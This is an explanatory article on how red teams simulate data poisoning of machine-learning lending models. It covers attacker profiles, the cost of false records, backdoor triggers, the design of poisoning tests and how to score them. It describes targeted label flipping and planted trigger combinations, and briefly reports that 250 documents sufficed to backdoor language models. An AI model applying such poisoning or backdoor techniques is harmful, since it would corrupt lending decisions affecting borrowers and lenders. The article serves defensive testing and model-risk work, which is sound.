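# Simulating data poisoning in red-team tests of machine-learning credit and lending models

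## What is a lending model, and what does it mean to poison one?

A lending model uses a borrower's application and credit history to estimate how likely they are to default, or what interest rate to charge. Lenders train these models on their own past loans to find patterns that separate borrowers who repaid from those who did not, then apply those patterns to new applicants. Anyone who can change the records of past loans can therefore change later decisions. Security researchers call this data poisoning. A red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker with the owner's permission, can rehearse it safely by altering records in an isolated copy of the data, training a model on that copy, and checking which decisions change.

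A hypothetical personal-loan lender has training data on 200,000 booked loans (loans it approved and paid out), of which 10,000, or 5%, ended in default. Such a low share is normal. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US non-profit research centre drafted with a working group of banks, puts delinquency at fewer than 10% of borrowers worldwide, and most banks aim for much less.

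### One loan from application to label

A woman asks this lender for a three-year loan of $8,000. She states her income, her job and what the money is for. The lender pulls her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories from many lenders. The file shows whether she has paid on time, how much of her available credit she uses, what kinds of accounts she has, how long she has had them, and how many she has applied for lately. With her permission, the lender may also read her bank account data, which show her wages and bill payments. Software turns all this into one row of fields.

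The model uses that row to compute the probability of default within a fixed period, such as twelve months. Many lenders convert the probability into a score on which higher means safer. FICO and VantageScore, the best-known American scores, run from 300 to 850. The lender then compares the score with a cut-off, above which it approves applicants and below which it declines them. In practice, lenders often review scores near the cut-off more closely. FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that automatically approves applicants at 700 and above, rejects those below 600, and looks more closely at everyone in between. The score can also determine the interest rate. In another FinRegLab example, a mortgage borrower with a score of 760 pays 6% and one with 660 pays 6.7%. A tampered model can therefore cost people money even if it changes no approvals.

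She scores 715 and gets the loan. If she stops paying during the twelve months, the lender records a default as the loan's repayment label. Otherwise, it records the loan as repaid for the purposes of the model. Declined applicants never produce a repayment label, a gap that researchers call selective labels. Staff also add labels. A fraud analyst who looks into the account may enter "confirmed fraud" or "cleared", and this review label may decide whether the loan counts as a default in training, drops out of the data, or goes into a separate fraud model.

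Eventually the row and its label join the training data, and the developers retrain the model. Banks retrain underwriting models in batches, so a model stays fixed until someone rebuilds it and puts the new version into use. They make little use of online learning, which updates a model as each record arrives, for credit decisions. Batch retraining gives people a chance to check new records before those records affect anyone, but that chance is limited because, according to FinRegLab, many institutions allow a refit on fresh data with some testing but without the full validation that a new model goes through. They also refit fraud models faster than underwriting models, so a false review label could affect a model well before a false repayment label does.

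### How records become scores

Logistic regression, the traditional method, gives every field one weight. The model multiplies each field by its weight and adds up the results, and the total is the logarithm of the odds of default:

log-odds of default = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

At the invented lender, the average odds are 1 to 19. Suppose training assigns a weight of about 0.7 to each recent late payment. Since e^0.7 is roughly 2, one late payment roughly doubles the odds, which moves a borrower from 5% to about 9.5%. Training finds the weights that make the recorded labels most probable. All 200,000 records affect the same weights, so false labels on one type of borrower also shift the scores of other people who share some of their field values.

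Gradient-boosted trees start from one guess for everybody, 5% here, and fit a small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no splits) to the gap between the guess and the labels. They add part of that tree's correction to the guess, fit another tree to the remaining errors, and repeat. XGBoost, a common implementation, can sum the outputs of thousands of trees. The resulting model can hold rules that apply only in context. In FinRegLab's example, a recent missed payment on a card the borrower hardly uses may be a much weaker sign of risk than one on a card in constant use. Such rules often let trees predict better than a plain logistic regression, which has one weight per field. At least in principle, they also leave more room for a planted rule, because a tree can isolate a few records that share an odd combination of fields and give them their own correction, which logistic regression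 can only approximate. Developers reduce that room by limiting the depth of the trees and penalising extreme corrections, but how much remains has to be measured.

Model builders usually grade the result by its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The invented lender's 10,000 defaulters and 190,000 repayers form 1.9 billion pairs, so an AUC of 0.80 means the model ranks the defaulter as riskier in 80% of them.

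AUC takes no account of the cut-off, so poisoning can change lending decisions near the cut-off while leaving the AUC almost unchanged. Suppose someone relabels a random 1,000 of the 10,000 defaults as repaid, which alters only 0.5% of all records. A model that fitted the altered data perfectly would give every applicant nine-tenths of the risk it gave before. The applicants would stay in the same order, so the AUC measured against the true outcomes would not change. But if the lender declines anyone with a predicted risk of 8% or more, an applicant previously at 8.5% would now come out at 7.65% and get the loan. Real models do not fit perfectly, so the ranking would also change a little.

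### Poisoning, evasion and ordinary bad data

Definitions usually distinguish poisoning from evasion by timing. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) places poisoning in the training stage, when an attacker inserts or modifies training records, and evasion in the deployment stage, when the attacker changes only the input to a finished model. A borrower who rearranges the details on her application until her score clears the cut-off is practising evasion. She doesn't change the model or anyone else's decision. Poisoning alters the model itself, so it affects everyone the model scores until the lender retrains it without the bad records.

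Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, treat poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another. In simplified form:

$$\min_{P}\; A(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, D \cup P)$$

D is the clean data and P the poisoned records. The inner problem is the lender's ordinary training, which finds the parameters θ, such as the weights in a logistic regression, that give the lowest error L on D and P combined. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses P so that the trained parameters score well on the attacker's objective A. The attacker never changes θ directly. Evasion has no inner problem because θ is already fixed. Few attackers would solve the poisoning problem exactly, and some methods do not involve solving it. Label flipping, where someone records the wrong outcome, is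 one of the simplest poisoning methods and needs no knowledge of the model.

Some cases fall between evasion and poisoning. A fraudster who invents an income to get one loan has committed evasion, but if the lender books the loan, the invented income also enters the training data. This is not poisoning in the strict sense, because the fraudster was not trying to influence the next model. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes that purpose in its definition, which says that the attacker deliberately injects crafted records to manipulate the model's behaviour.

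Poisoning also differs from ordinary mistakes because it is deliberate. Clerks mistype incomes, credit bureaus merge the files of two people with the same name, and a payment that posts late can turn a good loan into a recorded default. These errors tend to fall in different directions, so with enough records they partly cancel out. An attacker can place every false record so that it biases the model in the same direction. Accidents can sometimes do this too. If a broken data feed marks every loan from one branch as repaid, the effect on the model is the same as if someone had done it on purpose, so simulating the attack also teaches a tester something about the accident.

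Researchers measure the size of an attack by its poisoning rate, the share of all training records that are poisoned. Adding p poisoned records to n clean ones gives a rate of p/(n+p). If 2,000 false loan records are added to the invented lender's 200,000, the rate is 2,000/202,000, or just under 1%. This rate can understate an attack when defaults are rare. The 1,000 flipped labels above were 0.5% of all records but a tenth of the lender's default records.

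### What attackers might want

A degradation attack, called an "availability attack" in the research literature, aims to make the model worse in general. Someone with access to the loan system might flip repayment labels across the whole loan book, in both directions, so that the next model can no longer distinguish good borrowers from bad. The lender then turns away people who would have repaid and lends to people who will not. NIST warns that crude label flipping may require poisoning a large percentage of the records.

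A targeted attack changes decisions only for chosen applicants or segments. Suppose the invented lender has 400 past loans to self-employed builders in one town, and 40 of them defaulted. If an attacker changes 30 of those 40 labels to repaid, the segment's recorded default rate drops from 10% to 2.5%, while the rate for the whole book falls from 5% to 4.985%. The 30 records are 0.015% of the data. A model with enough detail to distinguish these builders from other borrowers could then score them among the lender's safest customers. AUC would barely change, because each defaulter accounts for one ten-thousandth of the AUC on the full 200,000 loans. Even if the poisoned model moved 40 defaulters from the riskiest end of the ranking to the safest, that alone could lower AUC by at most 0.004.

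A backdoor is a learned rule that gives the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and leaves other decisions unchanged. In lending, the trigger would be a combination of field values, perhaps an unusual loan term, a particular stated purpose and an income that ends in certain digits. The attacker plants records of past loans with this combination, all marked as repaid, and the model then approves later applicants who have it, whatever else is in their file. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both some of the training data and the application that triggers the rule. The idea comes from image recognition, where Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that adding a small patch and a false label to some training pictures could teach a classifier to misread any picture with the patch. Separate evidence is needed to show whether backdoors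 also work on tables of incomes and loan terms.

Simple models can be poisoned too. Goldblum and colleagues cite researchers who poisoned a spam filter by putting ordinary words into messages labelled as spam. The filter used naive Bayes, an even simpler method than logistic regression. Few cases are documented outside the laboratory. NIST describes poisoning as difficult to mount in the real world, and the cases it documents are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. None of these is a lending system, and all three kept updating on data from the public, which is close to the opposite of how banks build underwriting models. The incidents show that people do attack training data when they can reach it, but give little idea of how often anyone would try to poison a lender's data.

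### What a poisoning test adds, and who is involved

Lenders already test their models before use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, and it includes data quality among the things to examine. But validators mostly take the data as given. For instance, a validator may begin by recreating the model from its training data. This is a good check on the developer's code, but if somebody has tampered with the data, it will reproduce the tampered model. Validators also test the model on loans from a later period. This can expose the damage if the tampering stopped before that period began, but not reliably if both periods contain the same kind of false labels.

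A poisoning test examines how altered training records would change a model's decisions. The tester trains one model on the original data as a clean baseline, trains a second in the same way on a copy in which they have falsified known records, and compares the decisions. The baseline is "clean" only in the sense that the tester did not alter its data. Any earlier tampering would be present in the training data for both models, so the comparison shows how sensitive the model is to an attack but cannot rule out that one has already happened.

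Four people share the work at the invented lender, though titles differ from one firm to the next:

- The model developer chooses the data and the method and trains the model.
- The independent validator, who had no part in building it, checks the design and the results.
- The security tester plays the attacker on the copy. This person may know a lot about access rights and data pipelines and rather little about credit, and so needs the developer's help to run the training properly.
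- The model risk owner is accountable for the model's use and for acting on its weaknesses.

Banks often divide such duties among three lines of defence. In FinRegLab's description, business staff are responsible for the risk in their own models, a separate risk and compliance function validates and monitors the models, and internal audit checks that the other two are doing their jobs. The security tester has no obvious place in this scheme, although FinRegLab compares independent model review to red teaming in software and cyber security. The closest match is what the Federal Reserve calls effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise to criticise a model, the independence to stay objective and the standing to get it changed. A security tester will usually have the independence, but depends on the validator and the model risk owner for standing and often for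 credit expertise.

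## Who could alter a lender's training data, and what would it cost them?

Before falsifying records in the copy of the training data, the security tester has to decide whose tampering to imitate. A borrower filling in a form can change far less than an administrator with access to the whole database, so a test that gives the borrower the administrator's powers will overstate the damage a borrower could do.

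Security researchers usually describe an attacker by their goal, their knowledge and what they can alter. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) would add cost, because people attack only when they expect to gain more than they spend. In their summary of the literature, an attacker who flips labels needs to know the training data but only sometimes needs the model's parameters. In lending, attackers differ most in which records they can reach and what each false record costs them.

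### Applicants pay for every good record

An applicant chooses what to write on the form, such as her income, her job and the purpose of the loan. She can also shape part of her bureau file, for instance by paying down a card before she applies. But she can't enter a repayment label. The only way for an outsider to produce a genuine "repaid" record is to get a loan approved and then repay it with interest. She needs to know nothing about the model beyond what it takes to get approved. The checks in her way are the ones lenders already run against fraud: identity documents, proof of income, and searches for applications that share an address or a bank account. (Testers have to respect similar limits when they invent applicant records.)

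Suppose a ring of applicants wants to add 2,000 repaid loans to the invented lender's 200,000, a poisoning rate of 0.99%. Each loan is for $5,000 at 15% a year, repaid in 12 monthly instalments. The monthly rate is 1.25%, so each instalment is

$$\frac{5000 \times 0.0125}{1 - 1.0125^{-12}} \approx 451.29 \text{ dollars}$$

Twelve instalments come to $5,415.50, of which $415.50 is interest. For 2,000 loans the interest is about $0.83 million.

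This is only a rough estimate. The ring could earn interest on the borrowed money during the part of the year it holds it. With an average balance of about $2,770 per loan, a savings account paying 4% would return about $0.22 million in total. Repaying early would also reduce the interest owed on the loans. But the estimate leaves out the cost of finding or inventing 2,000 people who can pass the lender's checks, which could easily be the harder part.

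Adding repaid loans is also an inefficient way to change a model. In the example of the 400 builders' loans in one town, someone who could edit labels had to change only 30 to lower the recorded default rate to 2.5%. A ring that can only add repaid loans would need 1,200 of them, because 40 defaults are 2.5% of 1,600 loans. The ring would pay about half a million dollars in interest alone. The lender would also have four times as many builders from that town on its books, which it should notice.

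A simpler reason to doubt that a ring would bother is that ordinary fraud looks more profitable. If the ring can get 2,000 loans of $5,000 approved, it can keep the $10 million. To poison the model, it has to repay the loans with interest and wait for the lender to retrain. That could make sense for someone who expects much larger loans later or who isn't after money.

A false "defaulted" record is the opposite case, since the attacker keeps the loan money. Someone who wanted to make a group of borrowers look riskier could profit from doing so. However, the lender may recognise the fraud and label it during review, which could lead to the loan being excluded from the training data.

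### Brokers, bureaus and data vendors

A broker can alter training data at almost no cost because real customers repay the loans with their own money. Suppose one broker brings in 6,000 of the lender's 200,000 loans and writes the same false job title on many of the strongest applications. When those customers repay, their records combine a false job title with a true "repaid" label. The broker can alter at most 3% of the training data this way. Brokers also see which applications succeed, so they learn roughly which features lead to approval. The lender can check jobs against documents and compare each broker's loans with the rest, but it is unlikely to re-examine loans that perform well.

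Firms that report repayment histories to credit bureaus, known as furnishers, can alter a different set of fields. A furnisher can misreport balances, late payments and account ages for its own customers, but it can't change the repayment labels that another lender records. The number of training records it affects depends on how many customers it shares with that lender. It can guess that late payments count against applicants with little study of the lender's model. Bureaus may compare its reports with other data, and consumers may dispute errors, but they have no reason to dispute false reports that improve their credit histories.

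Prosecutors have alleged a scheme similar to data poisoning. In 2013 the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, accused a ring of inventing more than 7,000 identities (*Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam*). Its members allegedly set up dozens of sham companies that acted as furnishers, sending the credit bureaus false credit histories for invented people who supposedly owned or worked for them. The bureaus believed the reports, and the ring allegedly used the identities to obtain over 25,000 credit cards and run up debts that it never repaid.

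False bureau fields could therefore have entered the training data of any card issuer that kept these accounts. But the accounts were labeled as defaults, so a model trained on them would have learned that a spotless credit file is slightly riskier than it looks, the reverse of what the ring would have wanted.

The case also gives some idea of how large an applicant ring can get. In *Feds Bust Huge Credit Fraud Ring*, Bobkoff (2013) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that the fraud lasted at least six years. Prosecutors counted more than 1,800 mailing addresses and said the defendants spent millions of dollars on them and on credit reports for the invented people. If all 7,000 identities had each taken and repaid one loan from the invented lender, the poisoning rate would have been 3.4%. The real ring targeted many institutions over several years, so its share of any one lender's data was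 presumably much smaller.

Vendors of alternative data sell lenders information that traditional credit files may lack, such as rent payments or bank account histories. One change to a vendor's software could alter this data for every applicant the vendor covers. But the vendor normally doesn't know who defaulted, so it would struggle to make chosen defaulters look safe. The lender has already stored the values for old applications, so a change made today reaches only new ones, unless the lender buys historical data to build a new model.

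Lenders can compare a vendor's values with a second source and watch for sudden shifts in the averages. A shift across all records is easy to see, but a change to 2% of them may not be. The same is true of a compromised credit bureau feed, which FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes in its description of data poisoning. FINOS also warns about changed labels and about fraudsters feeding false information to systems that learn continuously, though underwriting models rarely do. It cites no incidents. Lenders that train a shared model without pooling their records (federated training) also have to trust one another's data.

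### Staff and intruders can edit labels almost for free

Fraud analysts can change review labels, but only on the cases they handle. If the invented lender's fraud team reviews 2,000 of the 200,000 loans, split evenly among ten analysts, one dishonest analyst could falsify at most 200 training records, or 0.1% of the total.

This may still be enough for a targeted attack. If the lender drops confirmed fraud from its training data, an analyst who marks 30 of the builders' 40 defaults as "confirmed fraud" leaves 10 defaults among 370 loans. The recorded default rate is then 2.7%, almost as low as if someone had relabelled all 30 as repaid. The analyst needs to know only what the lender does with the label, but would also have to be assigned those 30 cases. A second reviewer who sampled closed cases might well ask why one person had found so many fraudulent builders.

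Someone with permission to write to the data store can change any field or label in it, and may also be able to read the model's code. Relabelling 2,000 loans could take a single command, whereas the applicant ring would pay $0.83 million in interest. An insider risks losing their job and going to prison. An intruder with a stolen password has the same access, but may not know which tables the developers use.

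How easily this person can falsify the data depends on which copy they edit. In the loan system, a false "repaid" label has to agree with the payments received and the balance still owed. The extract that developers pull for training has no such constraint, so it is easier to falsify, but anyone who compares it with the loan system can find the changes. Access limits and logs also help, provided that the person making the edits doesn't control the logs. WatersTechnology's *Data Poisoning* cites Gary Yiu, head of IT audit at Bank of China (Hong Kong), who thinks that bank executives need to monitor the people who make the models.

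The alleged fraud at Tricolor, an American subprime car lender that filed for bankruptcy in September 2025, shows how little effort such edits can take. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* that the company had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral to its own lenders and investors when only about $1.4 billion was real. Tricolor had allegedly pledged some loans twice. According to the law firm Cadwalader's summary of the allegations, it had also edited delinquency and last-payment fields by hand so that overdue loans appeared eligible as collateral.

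Bloomberg's *Tricolor’s Excel Guy Failed to Fix Numbers in Alleged Fraud* (2025) reports that a finance executive made thousands of delinquent loans look current but failed to reduce their outstanding balances. This mistake exposed the scheme, because comparing the two columns showed that borrowers who were apparently paying on time owed too much. A more careful insider could have changed both columns. Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators fabricated customer payments as supporting records, according to Bloomberg's *Tricolor Founder Chu Charged With Alleged Fraud, DOJ Says*, so checking loan data against documents is reliable only if the documents are genuine.

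The Reynolds Center's *No credit, no problem* (2026) reports that Tricolor had over 60,000 outstanding loans when it collapsed. Even 2,000 falsified loans would have been about 3% of those. The edits were made to data for Tricolor's creditors, so they indicate what an insider can do, but not that any altered data reached a model. Three executives have pleaded guilty. The founder, Daniel Chu, pleaded not guilty to an expanded indictment in June 2026, according to The National Law Review's *DOJ Revives Rare 'Financial Kingpin' Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* (2026).

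### How much training data can outsiders really reach?

Most practitioners report that outsiders can't access their training data. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people working with AI. Of these, 71.6% said third parties had no access to the training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. Only 4.7% reported that third parties could access both the training data and the finished model's inputs, as most backdoor attacks require.

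Published attacks tend to alter a much larger share of the training data. Grosse and colleagues looked at 16 poisoning papers from an earlier review that focused on images, and found that the attacks in 13 of them altered 10–30% of the training data, while those in the other three altered more. To reach 10% at the invented lender, an applicant ring would have to add 22,222 loans, borrowing $111 million and paying $9.2 million in interest. A result at that rate may be useful for studying attacks by an insider, but it is close to irrelevant for attacks by applicants.

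The survey only partly applies to lending. Only 4.8% of respondents, about 13 people, worked at companies in finance and insurance. It covered access to the finished training set, but a lender's applicants help create that set without having access to it. The figures also exclude employees. Grosse and colleagues caution that they could measure only the channels practitioners know about, and that the real threat may be higher.

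Newer work doesn't fill the gap. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals about how concerned they were about attacks on machine learning. Concern correlated with a background in cyber security but not with one in machine learning. If this holds at banks, model developers may not be the ones who raise the risk of attacks, though 12 people are far too few to establish this.

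Researchers who study language models have also debated whether attackers can access training data. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) questions the common assumption that attackers can insert or modify this data, because developers can restrict access to it and encrypt it. Data from the open web is much more exposed. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

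The same survey reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, which suggests that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share of the training data. This result may not hold for models trained on tables of loans. If 250 loans were enough to poison a lending model, the interest on them would be only about $104,000, and a bigger loan book would not protect the lender.

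### No confirmed case of a poisoned lending model appears to be public

Some published examples that sound like real cases are hypothetical. *Model Poisoning*, by the security company Dreadnode, has a passage about a bank's credit scoring model that is headed "Real-World Example" but begins with the word "Imagine".

The documented cases are frauds whose false data could have ended up in a training set, but no one in either case is accused of trying to change a model. The New Jersey ring allegedly wanted credit, and Tricolor's executives allegedly wanted to borrow against bad loans.

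In 2016 LendingClub, an American online lender, discovered that someone had changed the application dates on $3.0 million of loans, part of a $22 million sale that departed from the investor's instructions. An outside firm then reviewed every other loan from that quarter and found no altered data, according to a company statement quoted by Future Nexus, a financial-technology site. Validators can use application dates to decide which loans to train on and which to keep for testing, so a false date could put a loan in the wrong set.

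LendingClub's investigation also found that its founder and three relatives had borrowed $722,800 in December 2009 to inflate the company's lending figures, Future Nexus reported. The loans were real, so this is the closest example here to a ring of applicants borrowing to create good records. If the borrowers repaid, a model trained on LendingClub's data would have treated the loans like any other good loans. This wasn't poisoning either, though, because the aim was to inflate the figures rather than to influence a model.

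The lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried to poison a lender's training data. A lender that found false labels might record them as fraud or bad data without asking whether someone was targeting the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that there are no clear ways to detect attacks on a model's integrity or identify who was responsible. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, found that the reporting of AI security incidents still lacked practical standards. The cost of good records is a better reason to think that applicants rarely attempt poisoning, but it doesn't rule out attacks by insiders.

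### Three attackers to simulate

The table groups these entry points into three profiles for a test on the invented lender. Brokers count as data suppliers because their customers repay the loans, and fraud analysts count as insiders with a narrow reach. The poisoning rates are estimates from the sums and cases above, since nobody seems to have measured them at real lenders.

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Cost of a false record | Main obstacles | Plausible poisoning rate |
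|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant ring | Application fields and some bureau fields; a "repaid" label only by repaying | What gets approved | About $415 in interest on a $5,000 loan, plus the cost of a convincing borrower | Identity and income checks; searches for linked applications | 0.05% to 1% (100 to 2,000 loans); 3.4% if a ring with 7,000 identities used one lender |
| Data supplier | The fields it supplies; no repayment labels | Which fields the lender uses, but usually not who defaulted | Close to zero, at the risk of losing the contract | Comparison with a second source; monitoring for sudden shifts | 1% to 5% for a broker or furnisher; up to 100% of records, in one field, for a vendor or bureau |
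| Insider, or intruder with the same access | Any field or label they have permission to edit | Up to full knowledge of the data and model | Close to zero, at the risk of dismissal and prosecution | Access limits, logs and comparison with payment records | 0.015% to 3% (30 to 6,000 records); more is possible but easier to notice |

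## How is a poisoning test set up and scored?

After choosing an attacker profile, the security tester at the invented lender can compare a clean model with a poisoned one. Most of the work is making the comparison fair, because retraining a model can change the results for some applicants even when nobody has tampered with the data.

### Before anyone alters a record

The tester first agrees on the scope in writing with the model risk owner. The agreement names the model, the data the tester may copy, the people who may see it and the deadline for destroying it. The agreement should also rule out any contact with live systems. Loan records contain personal data, so the lender's privacy staff will probably want input too.

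The agreement should also fix the cut-off and the measures before the test. A tester who tries five measures at several poisoning rates can nearly always find one alarming number. In *Same Model, Different People*, a study of how computer arithmetic affects fairness audits, Zhang and Chu (2026) fixed their cut-offs before they scored any test records and labelled each analysis as planned or exploratory.

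Next, the tester copies the training data, data-preparation code, training code and settings into an isolated environment that can't write back to the lender's systems. Every training run should use the same software and hardware. Zhang and Chu ran one already trained language model on 204,204 records from four tasks, including mortgage lending. Switching to faster but less precise arithmetic changed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and the two sets of people affected only partly overlapped. The effect is tiny, but training the clean model on one machine and the poisoned model on another adds a difference that poisoning didn't cause.

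The tester then trains the clean baseline. If its scores don't closely match those of the lender's live model, the copy is probably missing a step, and it's better to find that out now.

### Making the poisoned copy

The attacker profile limits what the tester may falsify. A tester simulating an applicant ring adds whole loan records, while one simulating a data supplier changes only the fields that supplier provides. A tester simulating an insider edits labels on existing loans, which leaves the training set at 200,000 records, so 200 edits give a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

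The tester keeps a list of every false record. Without that list, nobody could check later whether the lender's own controls identified the right records.

It helps if each higher poisoning rate keeps all the errors from the lower rate and adds more. Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* using "data polluters", programs that add a chosen type of error to a chosen share of the data. For errors in categories and labels, the version with 20% errors contained all the errors in the 10% version plus new ones. Any difference in results between two rates then comes from the added errors and not from poisoning an unrelated set of records.

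### Skipping the lender's data preparation exaggerates the damage

Before training a model, lenders remove duplicate records, drop loans with impossible or missing values, group incomes into bands and leave out cases that don't fit their definition of a good or bad loan. A tester who feeds poisoned records straight into the training algorithm skips these steps and can overstate how well the attack would work. For example, a planted pattern that depends on the last digits of an income disappears once the lender replaces incomes with bands.

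Removing duplicate records before training could make some poisoning attacks much less effective. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) added copies of individual test records, with the wrong label, to the training data. One of the 30 public datasets he used was a credit dataset, and he trained on 2,400 of its records at a time. One copy changed the prediction of CatBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model, for 20% of the targeted records, and three copies changed it for 85%. He didn't remove duplicates before training. A lender that did would reduce the three copies to one, and the attack's success rate would presumably fall to around 20%.

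The best direct evidence comes from image recognition. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated published attacks under more realistic conditions. When they added routine steps such as flipping and cropping the training pictures, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. These figures don't carry over to lending, where the data isn't flipped or cropped, but the attacks had looked far more dangerous when tested without a step that most image developers use.

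Preparation can also strengthen an attack. Because defaults are rare, some developers keep all of them and only a sample of the repaid loans. If the invented lender trained on its 10,000 defaults and a random 10,000 of its 190,000 repaid loans, one false default would make up 1/20,000 of the training data instead of 1/200,000. A false "repaid" record would have only about a 1 in 19 chance of being included. The tester can't work out the net effect of these steps by reasoning alone, so they have to run the whole pipeline.

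### Testing on later loans, many times over

Before creating any false records, the tester sets aside loans made after the training period, then uses them to compare the models. Borrowers on these later loans resemble the applicants the model will score in use. A loan's repayment label is known only after twelve months, so the newest usable loans are already a year old.

These test labels must be as accurate as the lender can make them. Budach and colleagues found that when a further 20% of test labels were wrong, a model could appear up to about 10% worse than it was. A tester can add a second, poisoned test set to learn what the lender's validators would see if the false labels continued into the later period. The tester still has to measure the actual harm on the untouched test set.

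A single poisoned model is weak evidence, so the tester repeats the training at several poisoning rates, using many random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices) at each rate. They should also vary which records they falsify. Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged 100 trials for each result, after finding that some earlier researchers had tested an attack on only one target image. The team also found that the same poisoning rate could have very different effects on datasets of different sizes, so a tester should report the number of false records alongside the rate and avoid shrinking the training data to save time.

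The test described so far covers one round of retraining. If the poisoned model's lending decisions would determine which borrowers supply the next training data, the tester has to simulate several rounds.

After the test, the tester destroys the poisoned data and models, including backups and temporary files, because a poisoned model looks like any other model file and somebody could put it into use by mistake. The tester keeps the code, random seeds, results and identifiers of the altered records, which are enough to repeat the test on a fresh copy of the data.

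### Are the false records worse than ordinary mistakes?

The tester trains another set of models with the same number of errors placed at random to measure how much the attacker gains by choosing which records contain errors.

The random errors should change labels in the same direction as the attack. If the tester flips 200 labels picked at random from the invented lender's loans, about 190 of the flips will turn repaid loans into defaults, because 95% of the loans were repaid. An insider who wants to make borrowers look safe relabels defaults as repaid, so a fair control would do the same to 200 defaults picked at random.

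When the attack adds new records, a stricter option is to train each model a second time with the same records carrying their true labels. Alparslan did this for every model, using the copied records from his attack. In his random forest, CatBoost and logistic regression models, the correctly labeled copies changed none of the correct predictions, so the false labels must have caused the changes he saw in the attack.

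*How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) tests what random errors alone can do, using a public dataset of 32,581 loans. Maurino falsified 30% or 50% of the training labels, kept the test data clean and compared the models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a model catches more defaulters and falls when it raises more false alarms. With 30% false labels, F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.56 for logistic regression and from 0.66 to 0.55 for a random forest. With 50%, logistic regression scored almost zero, as expected, because flipping half of the labels at random leaves nothing to learn from.

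Budach and colleagues used smaller steps of 10 percentage points and five random seeds per setting. Their three classification datasets included one of German loans. With up to 20% of the training labels wrong, most of their models lost no more than 10% of their F1 score. Models can evidently tolerate many scattered errors, so a tester needs this control before attributing a drop in performance to the attacker's skill. But even a 10% error rate is more than three times the highest rate that looks plausible for an insider, so neither study can replace a control at the attacker's own rate.

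### How much do clean models differ from each other?

The tester also needs to know how much the clean model's scores change when they retrain it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats a person's credit score as one of the range of outcomes that a training procedure could have produced. One clean model might approve an applicant close to the cut-off and the next might decline them, so the tester should count only the changes beyond this normal variation.

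Changing only the seed may not capture all of the spread. Logistic regression usually gives the same weights on every run with the same data, so its spread would be zero. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports that changing only the seed underestimates how much similarly good models disagree about people. A tester can get a more realistic spread by also drawing a new random sample of the training loans for each run and using the same samples for the clean and poisoned models.

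When Maurino duplicated 30% of the training records, the F1 score of logistic regression rose from 0.79 to 0.96. He suggests that duplication may have helped the models generalise. That is hard to believe, since copies of randomly chosen loans contain no new information, and Budach and colleagues found that duplicates made little difference to most models. Something else may have changed between the two runs, but the tables can't be used to check this because they give one score per setting and no measure of spread.

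### Five measures

**Change in AUC** is the poisoned models' average AUC minus the clean models' average. It can miss changed decisions near the cut-off, so the tester needs the other measures too.

**Change in calibration** is how much poisoning alters the match between predicted and actual defaults. If a model gives 1,000 borrowers an average risk of 5%, about 50 of them should default. The tester checks this for all borrowers together, for each band of scores and for any group the attacker targeted.

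A decision is **flipped** when one model approves an applicant and the other declines them at the same cut-off. The tester reports new approvals and new refusals separately, because 500 of each would leave the approval rate unchanged. This measure doesn't require repayment labels, so it can include applicants the lender turned away.

**Change in expected loss** turns the flipped decisions into money. For everyone a model approves, the tester adds up

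$$\text{probability of default} \times \text{amount owed at default} \times \text{share of that amount lost}$$

The default probabilities should come from the clean baseline, or from actual outcomes where the lender has them. A poisoned model underestimates the risk of the people it wrongly approves, so its own probabilities would understate the loss.

**Attack success rate** is the share of targeted test records that receive the attacker's chosen output. The tester subtracts the clean baseline's rate on the same records, because some of those applicants would have been approved anyway.

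### An invented result

Suppose an insider wants the lender to approve more self-employed builders. The training data has 4,000 loans to builders, of which 300 defaulted. The tester relabels 200 of those defaults as repaid, which lowers the builders' recorded default rate from 7.5% to 2.5%. The poisoning rate, which is the share of all training records that the tester altered, is 0.1%.

The tester trains twenty clean models and twenty poisoned ones and scores them all on 20,000 later loans. The clean models have an average AUC of 0.742 and the poisoned ones 0.739, each with a standard deviation of 0.002. The standard error of the difference is

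$$\sqrt{\frac{0.002^2}{20} + \frac{0.002^2}{20}} \approx 0.0006$$

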